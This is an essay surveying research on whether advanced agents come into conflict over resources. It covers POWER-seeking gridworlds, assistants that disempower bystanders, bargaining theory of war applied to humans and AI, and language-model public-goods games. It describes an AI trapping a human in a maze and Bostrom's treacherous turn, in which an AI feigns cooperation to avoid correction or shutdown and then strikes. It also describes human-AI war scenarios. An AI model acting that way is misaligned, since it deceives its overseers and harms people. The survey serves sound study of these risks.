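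While trying different discount factors, the researchers were surprised to see signs of the blocking option appear fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. Below that point, they say, the AI's POWER did not visibly benefit from positions where it could block the exit. They did not publish the data. The change may look abrupt partly because of how the discount factor relates to the planning horizon. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the average distance of the rewards that the agent counts from 10 steps to 100, so the change could be gradual in terms of how many steps ahead the agent looks.

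### Does foresight make conflict worse?

The dead end is the best evidence so far for the claim that agents avoid fighting over resources until they are sufficiently advanced. With the same maze, rule against sharing cells and unrelated goals, an AI gains from shutting the human in only if it plans far enough ahead. The exit also resembles a resource, since both agents can use it and one can deny it to the other.

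The correlations don't support the claim that agents come into conflict over resources as they become more advanced. In neither version of the maze does the correlation become more negative when the agents plan further ahead. When agents can share a cell, it weakens from −0.54 for short-sighted agents to −0.32 for far-sighted ones, and when they can't, it is −0.45 for both. The researchers emphasize the effect of making contact possible by not letting agents share a cell, which reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents by 0.09 and increases it between far-sighted ones by 0.13. But that compares two different worlds, and the claim about timing is about agents that become more advanced in the same world.

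However, the correlation weights every state equally, including those the agents would rarely visit, and only a handful of states involve the trap. Foresight could create a serious new danger in those few states while reducing interference everywhere else, and the correlation might not change. The correlation also doesn't measure how much POWER the human loses, so a strong correlation could reflect trivial losses. Results are published for only two horizons, so it is hard to say what happens between them.

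Both agents' planning horizons also increased together. The human's horizon changes the habits it learns before the AI arrives, so the results can't separate the effect of the AI's foresight from that of the human's.

Foresight may not be the right kind of advancement to test. Stavrianos wrote about agents getting smarter, but the AI with a discount factor of 0.1 pursues its goal perfectly and gives very little weight to later rewards. In real systems, planning many steps ahead is difficult and more capable systems tend to be better at it, so the discount factor is a reasonable stand-in for that part of ability but a poor one for the rest.

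### A human who cannot fight back

The human in the maze learned its habits while the AI moved at random, so it never learned that the AI might trap it. It has no reason to avoid the dead end or to leave quickly when the AI approaches. A person who expected the danger would be harder to trap. In early tests, also unpublished, the human was even easier to exploit if it had learned alongside an AI that followed a fixed routine instead of moving at random.

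In the model, the AI knows the human's policy exactly. A reader asked Harris whether two agents with the same goal might still arm themselves and fight over resources if neither could be sure what the other was thinking. Harris replied that the model offers little insight into imperfect information. When another reader asked about chess, Harris said the definition was not much use there either, because the only chess game it could represent would be a person against a superintelligent AI. The timing claim is largely about agents that might fight each other, and the model cannot represent two roughly equal opponents well.

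The agents in these experiments also don't fight. An AI that blocks the exit meets no resistance, so no harm from conflict offsets its gain. The researchers calculated each position's average value over many goals, but did not report how often an AI with a particular goal goes to the corridor and blocks it. A position can have a higher average value without being the best choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues showed this with an agent that usually does best by going to the state with less POWER.

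Harris and simonsdsuo described their conclusions as resting on anecdotal examples, and their posts cover only a small handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They expected misalignment by default to hold up in other settings but said it would be good news if they were wrong. They also suggested trying more realistic goals. In the experiments, every state has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whereas real rewards are often sparse, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. An agent with one very valuable outcome available might have a stronger reason to shut others out, or no reason to interfere with them.

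Ten days after the maze post, Gladstone AI released the code as POWERplay, a free toolkit for estimating POWER in small simulated worlds. The code can reproduce every figure in the series, and the company hoped that a graduate student could replicate the results within an hour and have new ones within a week. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)*, an index of posts, lists the announcement with no comments, and no independent replication of the maze results seems to have appeared. Rerunning the code would only check the calculations, and a more informative experiment would raise the AI's discount factor while keeping the human's fixed, then let the human relearn once the AI had arrived.

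### Assistants that get in the way

Yang and colleagues used a similar design to train assistants to help a user while a bystander was nearby. In the first version of the study, from November 2025, the user and the bystander learned alongside an assistant that acted at random. The researchers then froze both people's policies and trained the assistant. In the revised version, the two people follow a program that plans a path to their goals.

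The researchers built a test suite, Disempower-Grid, for these experiments. Each world is a 5×5 grid. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal cell, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Neither person's reward depends on the other's. The layout generator starts the user in a spot that boxes can close off, so the assistant usually has something useful to do.

To measure a person's influence, the researchers simulate each of the person's possible first moves many times and look at where the person is three steps later. The person has a lot of influence if different first moves tend to lead to different places, and none if they all lead to the same place.

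The researchers examined some of the layouts where the bystander lost the most influence and found three causes besides freezing. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes sometimes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. An assistant that could move any box left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user's goals never appeared there, so opening the corner never helped the user.

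The first two cases closely resemble the AI in the dead end, with one agent occupying a place that another needs. In the third, the assistant harms the bystander only by leaving a box where it is, so a machine that is indifferent to someone can leave them worse off without competing with them.

The study gives little support to the idea that conflict grows steadily with ability. The differences between assistants that could only push boxes and those that could also pull them were small enough to be due to chance. Among assistants trained to maximize the user's influence, those that could move any box on the grid did harm much less often than those that could move only nearby ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. The same reasoning could apply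 to resources more generally, since an agent that can get what it needs in several ways has less reason to take the one thing another agent depends on.

Assistants that inferred the user's goal became much more harmful when they could freeze the bystander. Freezing acts directly on the other person, whereas moving boxes acts on the surroundings. So the kind of ability an agent gains seems to matter, and so does the amount.

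None of this tests the effect of foresight, because every assistant was trained with a discount factor of 0.99. The measure of influence might also miss the most interesting effect in the maze. A person's influence is formally defined to depend on what the trained assistant will do next, but the program that estimates it makes everyone else move at random during the three simulated steps. An assistant already standing in a doorway therefore lowers the bystander's estimated influence, but one waiting two steps away, ready to step into the doorway, may hardly change it. The AI's POWER in the maze was highest in just such a waiting position.

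In a separate test, the researchers trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence, using 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. With the joint objective, the bystander's influence rose in about half of these and did not change significantly in the rest. The gains were small. In the first version of the study, the bystander's influence averaged about 2 percent above its level with a random assistant. The joint objective also increased the bystander's reward and reduced the user's. Although their goals were independent, the two people were in effect competing for the assistant's help.

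## When fighting over resources pays and when a bargain is better

Unlike the human in the maze, a real opponent can inflict heavy losses on an agent that tries to take a resource, or offer part of it in exchange for peace. Political scientists have studied the choice between fighting and bargaining mainly to explain wars between states. In their models, an agent that becomes stronger can demand a larger share of whatever both sides want, but strength alone doesn't give it a reason to fight.

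### Five reasons for early peace

There are at least five reasons a weak agent might leave alone something it wants, and when peace will end depends on which of them apply.

An agent may still be able to get what it needs elsewhere, like the two robots on a planet with unclaimed land. Peace then lasts until the free land runs out. The physicist Frank Tipler made a stronger claim, that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a machine able to collect energy in the asteroid belt could also collect it on Earth. Each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Tipler's conclusion follows only if taking this energy would not be worthwhile for the machine. Abundance could still delay a conflict if the machine can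 expand only so fast and starts with whatever is easiest to take.

An agent may also fail to see that it could take the resource. A program that runs a warehouse, for example, may never work out that it could get more electricity by cutting off the building next door. The agent stops being peaceful once it finds such a plan, which could happen suddenly and without any change in its goals or strength. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theory can't predict when this would happen, because it assumes that the agent overlooks nothing.

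An agent that sees that it could fight may hold back because it would lose. Whether it would lose depends on its strength relative to its opponent's, so peace could end because the opponent has become weaker, even if the agent has learned nothing new.

An agent may also avoid fighting because it needs the other party. Neyer (2022) argues in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* that an AI that is made of breakable parts and understands the world imperfectly might treat people very gently, for fear of destroying something it relies on. Neyer, who had worked on data center reliability at Google, wrote that it is really hard to get a robot to reseat optical cables reliably, whereas people do such work cheaply. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this was a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually automating away their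 work. He added that many rulers who needed cheap labor had enslaved people instead of treating them gently. Neyer agreed that enslavement was a risk, and suggested that one warning sign of the dependence ending would be a sealed data center whose machines do all their own repairs and need nothing from outside except discarded electronics.

Finally, the agent may be waiting. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates because its operators would otherwise correct it or shut it down, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Unlike an agent that merely expects to lose, a waiting agent has a particular reason to hide its interest in a resource, so its good behavior is poor evidence of what it will do later.

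All of these agents look equally peaceful. An observer could try to tell them apart by making the resource scarce, pointing out the plan, weakening the opponent or offering a substitute for the opponent's help. But an agent that was waiting for a chance to fight would have a strong reason to stay peaceful if it suspected a test.

The claim that agents avoid fighting until they become sufficiently advanced fits some of these cases better than others. If agents are at peace because resources are plentiful, a shortage can end that peace even if nobody becomes more advanced. A weak agent that lacks the foresight and self-control to wait might also attack too early and lose, in a fight that a more advanced agent would postpone.

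### When taking a resource pays

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a simple model of an agent that wants resources from a place it cares nothing about. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among them, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has sent there. Its final score is the sum of the values it places on the state of each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state there equally. People might live in such a region, and what happened to them would not affect the agent's score.

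Suppose the agent can eventually get at least as many resources out of such a region as it uses to extract them, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy used to make it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent could use those resources to do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts something from the region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the extra resources are worth more to it elsewhere than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

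However, an agent that did useful work for the inhabitants in return for electricity would also be extracting something, so it would satisfy the theorem too. The harsher conclusion, that the agent takes nearly everything, comes from an example called the Bit Universe.

In this universe each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or it can use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose people live in a region with four bits, and the agent cares only about another region, with four 0s. If it leaves the people alone, it must burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it ends up with four 1s.

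People would not be safe even if the agent cared about their region too. It would then turn the bits there into 1s or burn them for use elsewhere, leaving at most one 0. Anyone who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it either way.

Nobody defends the bits in this example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's general rule is that a machine strips a region of resources "whenever doing so yields net resources", and stripping a defended region uses up more resources. Suppose the people's region holds 100 units of energy. A weak machine would use 130 units to overcome their defenses, so it leaves them alone. If better technology reduces that to 90 units, the machine gains by attacking, even though its goal hasn't changed.

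Trade changes this threshold. Critics such as Mark Waser have argued that cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so intelligent machines would tend to be ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than force, but they expect this to last only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity. If the machine in the example gains 70 units by trading with the people, and attacking them would end the trade, then force is worthwhile only once it would use up fewer than 30 units.

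The threshold gives the timing claim a mechanism that doesn't depend on Stavrianos's scarcity theorem. Unlike Tarsney's argument about absolute power, it applies to any resource worth taking. But each resource has its own threshold, so a machine too weak to take a defended power station could still strip an undefended field at once. The model also understates what people can do, because it lets them destroy whatever the machine sends into their region but not anything it keeps elsewhere.

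People could also offer the machine a better deal. Once the machine's losses from an attack fall to 20 units, it nets 80 by attacking, more than the 70 it earns from trade. The people would lose everything in an attack, so they would do better to offer it 85 and keep 15.

### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides would fight when war destroys things and both could have done better by agreeing to the eventual outcome without fighting. Even if each side expects to gain from a war, that is not enough to explain it, because some deal should usually give both of them more.

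Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any way. If they fight, each loses 10 whoever wins, and the winner takes the whole prize. If A wins with probability p, it expects 100p − 10 from a fight, and B expects 100(1 − p) − 10. A therefore prefers any share above 100p − 10 to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than 100p + 10. Fearon calls the interval between these limits the bargaining range. Here it is 20 wide, which is the total that A and B would lose by fighting.

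| A's chance of winning | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | A's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 80 to 100 |
| 1 | 90 | −10 | 90 to 100 |

As A gets stronger, it can demand more, but a deal is always available. Even when A is certain to win, it would accept 90 to avoid the losses from fighting. A would have no reason to accept less than everything only if it were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting.

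The initial division may not match the two sides' strength. If A holds 40 and its chance of winning has risen to 0.9, it would rather fight than keep that division. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that when both sides have full information and fighting destroys resources, the other side always does better to give way, however much it has to concede. B can hand over another 40 and keep 20, whereas it expects nothing from a fight. A gets no more than it expected from fighting, so B keeps the 20 that the fight would have destroyed.

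A peaceful settlement can still be a catastrophe in Turner's sense. When A's chance of winning is 0.9, B keeps at most 20, and it might need 30 to survive. An advanced AI could ruin people through a series of deals that they couldn't improve on by fighting.

Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war by itself, because the sides can usually add money or other issues to the deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars between families. Powell argues that a deal exists even if nobody can split the prize. If A and B are equally strong, drawing lots gives each of them an expected 50, compared with 40 from a fight. But the loser may then fight anyway, so the real obstacle is that neither side can commit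 to accepting the result.

### When strength is private

Deals can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and fighting would use up 10 units of each side's resources. If A and B each believe they have a 0.9 chance of winning, each wants at least 80 units, so no split of the prize satisfies both. A deal is possible as long as their two estimates add up to no more than 1.2. If fighting used up fewer resources, a smaller disagreement would be enough to prevent a deal.

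Fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon attributes differing estimates to information that one side has and the other lacks. He argues that the sides don't simply share this information because each can get a better deal by seeming stronger or more willing to fight than it is. Neither therefore has good reason to believe what the other says.

A small example shows how this can lead a rational agent to risk war. A and B are equally strong, and fighting would cause A losses of 10, whoever wins. A doesn't know what B's losses would be, but thinks 10 and 40 are equally likely. If A demands 60, B will agree in either case. If A demands 90, B will agree only if its losses would be 40. Otherwise B will fight, and A can expect to end up with 40. Demanding 90 gives A an average of 65, so A does that and accepts an even chance of war. B can't prevent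 this by saying that its losses would be only 10, because it would say the same if they would be 40.

Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at about one half if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

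### When one side is getting stronger

Two agents that know everything about each other may still fight if one is growing stronger. Suppose a resource yields 100 now and 1,000 later. An established agent and its rival each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but the rival's chance will later rise to 0.9. A war reduces each side's payoff by 10, and the winner keeps the resource permanently.

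If the established agent fights now, it expects half of 1,100, minus 10, which is 540. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 now. Later it will have only a 0.1 chance of winning a fight, and the rival will fight rather than let it have more than 110. Peace is therefore worth at most 210 to the established agent, so it attacks.

Both sides would prefer a deal in which the established agent takes the 100 now and 450 later. Each would then get 550, which is 10 more than it expects from a war. But once the rival is stronger, it can expect 890 from fighting, so it would have no reason to hand over 450. Both can foresee this, so the established agent can't rely on the rival's promise to pay. Conflict may therefore come while the two are evenly matched, before either is dominant.

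With these numbers, even a small rise in the rival's chance of winning would be enough to make attacking worthwhile. If that chance were going to rise only to 0.58, peace would be worth at most 530 to the established agent, still less than the 540 it expects from attacking. Attacking would be less attractive if war were more destructive. With the original rise to 0.9, it would stop being worthwhile if a war, now or later, did at least 175 of damage to each side.

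Fearon's own version has infinitely many periods, and the rising side makes a demand in each one. The declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is what war costs the declining side, and δ is the discount factor. The whole prize is worth 1 in each period.

Under this condition, whether an agent attacks depends on how much it cares about the future. If p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.9 and c is 0.1, an agent attacks only if its discount factor is above about 0.58. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore attacks, while one with a discount factor of 0.1 doesn't, because it cares too little about the future in which it will be weak. The corridor result in the maze also depended on foresight, but there the AI gained from trapping the human, while here the agent that attacks is the one becoming weaker relative to its rival.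 Fearon stresses that this agent may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

The rising side can sometimes prevent such a war by giving up part of its new strength. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to give them less reason to attack it.

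A deal can shift power if the disputed resource is a source of strength. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Transferring energy or computing power could likewise shift power among machines. But Fearon adds that this causes war only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly raise one side's chances of winning. If the two sides can trade the resource in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the balance between them.

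A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each side then expects 55 from a surprise attack, so a stable split would have to give each side at least 55 out of 100, which is impossible. Powell attributes this problem, and those created by a growing rival or a strategic resource, to large and rapid shifts in power.

He also describes how peace can fail when maintaining it requires too much spending. If each side had to spend 15 on defenses to preserve an equal split of the prize, it would keep 35, while a fight that ended the rivalry for good would give it an expected 40.

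### Humans and machines as rivals

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He considers only AIs that reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans, so any war he predicts would start while the two sides are roughly equal. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little risk, and much stronger ones because they would need to bargain with people as little as people need to bargain with ants.

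Goldstein argues that the two sides would find it unusually hard to judge who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of victory, there is no record of earlier wars between humans and machines, and weapons such as poison gas might have no effect on a computer. He recognizes that two sides that are equally unsure could still agree on the odds, but replies that humans and AIs may analyze evidence in very different ways, that bluffing is easier when strength is hard to measure, and that people may be overconfident. Some may assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see nothing to bargain over.

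The overconfidence seems more important than the difficulty of measurement. In the example with a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to as much as 1.2 before a deal becomes impossible. Ordinary uncertainty might not push the total past 1.2, but if one government is certain of victory, a deal is possible only if the other puts its own chance at 0.2 or less.

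Goldstein's other main argument is that AIs are likely to grow stronger over time. Developers can improve them with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AIs may eventually improve themselves. In the example of the growing rival, humanity would be the established agent, with a reason to act before the balance of power shifted. The most obvious concessions would also shift it, because an AI that is allowed to improve itself becomes stronger and an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker.

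This argument works only if people see the change coming. If they underestimate how fast AIs are improving, they have less reason to attack early, so ignorance about AI might prevent one kind of war while making another more likely. The change must also be fast. Goldstein notes that rational agents may still be able to bargain through a gradual one.

He also worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. He models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights totally, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better to show restraint only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies have often relied on obvious limits, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no civilians or territory,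 and their data centers may be inside human cities. This is a reason to expect a war to be more destructive, though not to expect it sooner.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs property rights so that they gain more from trade. He also suggests giving them their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Trade would raise the threshold at which force pays, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. But property and territory would also make AIs stronger, and could cause the shift in power that he wants to slow down.

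### Whether advanced agents could make better deals

Advanced agents might instead fight less, because they could be much better than people at proving what they know and keeping their promises. Jesse Clifton considers this possibility in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of the work people do.

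One AGI could let another inspect a copy of it, which would show how strong it was and what it had committed to do. Two AGIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Either method could help the rival in the earlier example, whose promise of 450 was worthless because nobody could enforce it.

If agents can prove how strong they are, that is sometimes enough to make all of them reveal it. Strong agents do so to get better deals, and agents of middling strength follow so that nobody takes them for weak, until silence itself is a sign of weakness. Agents can still stay silent if the proof would also reveal a vulnerability, as Japan's war plan would have done in 1904. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could let copies of themselves examine each other in private and report only what the bargain required.

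Machines might be able to make peace with one another on terms that humans could not verify or match, because humans can't copy their own minds for inspection. This would count against the claim that advanced agents fight one another, but it would do little to protect humans.

Clifton gives three conditions under which AGIs might fail to use these methods. They might be racing one another, so that an agent that took the time to build a more transparent successor would fall dangerously behind. They might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learned to inspect one another or design successors, in which case early AGIs would be little better than humans at avoiding war. Or the task might be too hard even for very advanced agents, if they could only find out how willing another civilization is to fight by running resource-intensive simulations of it.

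The first two conditions apply early in the development of AGI. If they are the main obstacles, the most dangerous period would come when agents could already do great damage but could not yet make reliable agreements. After that period, more capable agents would fight less, contrary to the timing claim.

Even with better methods of commitment, two agents could still end up fighting because they committed themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B are equally strong and could settle for 50 each. Each considers binding itself to fight unless it gets 60. An agent that does this gets 60 if the other gives way, but if both do it, they fight and each expects 40. The commitment looks worthwhile to any agent that thinks the other will probably give way. If both think so, they go to war even though each knows how strong the other is. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance to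 bargain again if their commitments clash.

He also warns that partial progress could make matters worse, because an agent whose threats are more believable may make more of them, and some will fail and have to be carried out.

Agents might also have preferences that make fighting less bad for them. Clifton's examples include a taste for risk, a refusal to settle for less than one's preferred terms, and spite, which means valuing another agent's loss. In the earlier example, A and B are equally strong and each accepts any share above 40. If each also counts every unit the other receives as a loss of half a unit, neither will accept less than about 47, and the range of deals both would accept shrinks from 20 units to about 7. If each counts the other's gains as full losses, only an exactly equal split is as good as fighting for both. The destruction from fighting then no longer matters to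 either of them, because it hurts both equally, and they are playing a zero-sum game of the kind Stavrianos and Turner's theorem covers.

Training could produce such preferences. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own reward to reduce an opponent's. Whether a more advanced agent fights may therefore depend less on its capability than on whether its training rewarded doing well or doing better than others.

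## Experiments that vary the ability of learning agents

In bargaining models, both sides already know how to fight, but learning agents have to discover how, so researchers can observe whether they fight more or less as they improve. Several teams have made agents share a limited resource and varied either the supply or the agents' abilities. Greater ability increased conflict in some of these experiments and reduced it in others, often depending on whether fighting or getting along took more skill.

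### Apples and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. The players move around a grid and earn 1 point for every apple they pick. Each apple grows back after a set number of steps. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

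The agents started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. Each agent used a neural network to estimate how much reward an action would eventually bring. Each treated the other player as part of its surroundings and did not reason about what that player was learning. The researchers measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play. They varied scarcity by changing how fast the apples grew back, and the benefit of an attack by changing how long the victim stayed away.

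Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or a victim stayed away for a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful or the victim soon returned. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they nearly always fired more. This modestly supports the timing claim, since practice alone made some agents more aggressive, but the supply of apples seems to have mattered more than practice.

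Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents. Agents with a higher discount factor, which care more about later reward, attacked more often, probably because the benefit of an attack comes only after a delay. Suppose an agent picks one apple per step while its rival is around and two when it is alone. An attack takes five steps, during which the agent picks nothing, and removes the rival for the next 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives up apples with a discounted value of 4.9 and gains apples with a discounted value of 21.1, so it attacks. With a discount factor of 0.8, it would give up 3.4 and gain only 1.6, so it doesn't attack.

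Even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. The apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, so an agent gained nothing by driving its rival away. Foresight had a similar effect in the maze, where only a far-sighted AI benefited from trapping the human. In Gathering, however, both players were learning and either could shoot back.

The size of an agent's network limits how complicated a behavior it can learn, and the researchers suggest thinking of it as cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks fired more, and DeepMind (2017) reports in its summary of the work that this was true however scarce the apples were. Picking apples requires almost no attention to the other player, whereas hitting a moving rival requires tracking it and aiming. The agents with smaller networks had the same reward and the same reason to attack, so they fired less because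 they were less capable rather than out of restraint.

Another kind of ability had the opposite effect. Agents that learned from a larger store of recent experience, which contained more of the other player's behavior, attacked less. Leibo and colleagues explain that extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. Better defense makes attacks less worthwhile, as it does in the bargaining models, and attack need not always improve faster than defense.

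### Why the wolves reversed the result

In the team's other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close, on the premise that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Defection means hunting alone, and the researchers measured it by how far the average number of wolves at a capture fell below two.

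Wolves with larger networks hunted together more often. Unlike hunting alone, this requires wolves to coordinate. Sometimes they learned to find each other first and then go after the prey together, and sometimes they learned that whoever found the prey should wait for the other.

| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Care more about later reward | More | More |
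| Larger store of experience | Fewer | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

In both games, a larger network made agents better at the behavior that was harder to learn, which was attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack.

Two conflicts can have the same payoff structure even though greater ability makes one worse and the other better. Leibo and colleagues took agents that had learned to be peaceful or aggressive under different conditions, matched them against each other and recorded what each earned. The payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma in most of the Gathering settings that posed a social dilemma, and in some Wolfpack settings.

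This limits what Gathering can show about advanced agents in general. Whether attacking is harder than sharing depends on the resource. Taking an undefended field may be easy, while agreeing on how to share a river may take years of negotiation. In the researchers' example of a narrow corridor, it takes coordination both to stand aside for a partner and to block a rival. Difficulty should also matter less once an agent is good enough to attack or share. Its choice would then depend on which option brings more reward, and more ability need not change which one that is.

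Wolfpack is also only loosely a conflict over a resource, because a wolf that hunts alone passes up a larger reward for both wolves but doesn't attack its partner. And the agents in both games were simple. Leibo and colleagues compare the agents' learning to how animals form habits, and say it covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit, not conscious deliberation.

### Reasoning and generosity

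Training on huge amounts of human writing already gives language models the concepts of an attack, a gift and a Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers have therefore tested a different ability in them, working through a problem in writing before answering. Models whose training emphasizes this are called reasoning models.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a group project. The project doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so keeping them earns 50 more whatever the others do. But each player ends up with 200 points if all four contribute, compared with 100 if nobody does.

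OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced contributions by 57.7 percent. Li and Shirado then compared models with and without reasoning from four companies.

| Company and models | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
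|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Reasoning reduced contributions in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude contributed almost as often with reasoning as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points even without reasoning. Most pairs also contain separately trained models, which may differ in other ways. The tests of GPT-4o with extra steps and Claude with extended thinking come closer to changing only the reasoning, and their results differ. So selfishness does not seem to follow automatically from reasoning, and a model's other training probably matters a great deal.

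The reasoning steps may also have influenced the answers. In one trial that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although it was never instructed to put its own points first.

The quick contributions are hard to classify as either restraint or incompetence. Li and Shirado suggest that they come from training in which human feedback rewards cooperative answers. GPT-4o's generosity looks more like a habit than a considered decision, because it mostly disappeared when the model worked through the payoffs. Claude's contributions are more plausibly restraint, since it kept contributing after working through the payoffs.

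Keeping one's points is also different from attacking someone. In another of the study's games, one player has taken points from a second, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did this in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. The reasoning model, o1, was less willing both to help and to give up points to punish, so the researchers describe it as withdrawing from others rather than acting offensively. Reasoning had mixed effects on punishment among the DeepSeek and Claude models.

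Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups made up entirely of o1. These totals appear to be a group's combined gain over what its members would have had if they had all kept everything, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less the group earned. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, contributions started at 57.5 percent and settled below 50 percent.

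### Contributions and punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave groups of seven agents a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them. Agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

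The researchers classed an agent as a free rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The table shows some of the models they tested, and its last column is an estimate based on the payoff rules. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so without punishment an agent would earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token of the average contribution. Punishment destroys tokens, so it should account for any shortfall.

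| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Payoff per round | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

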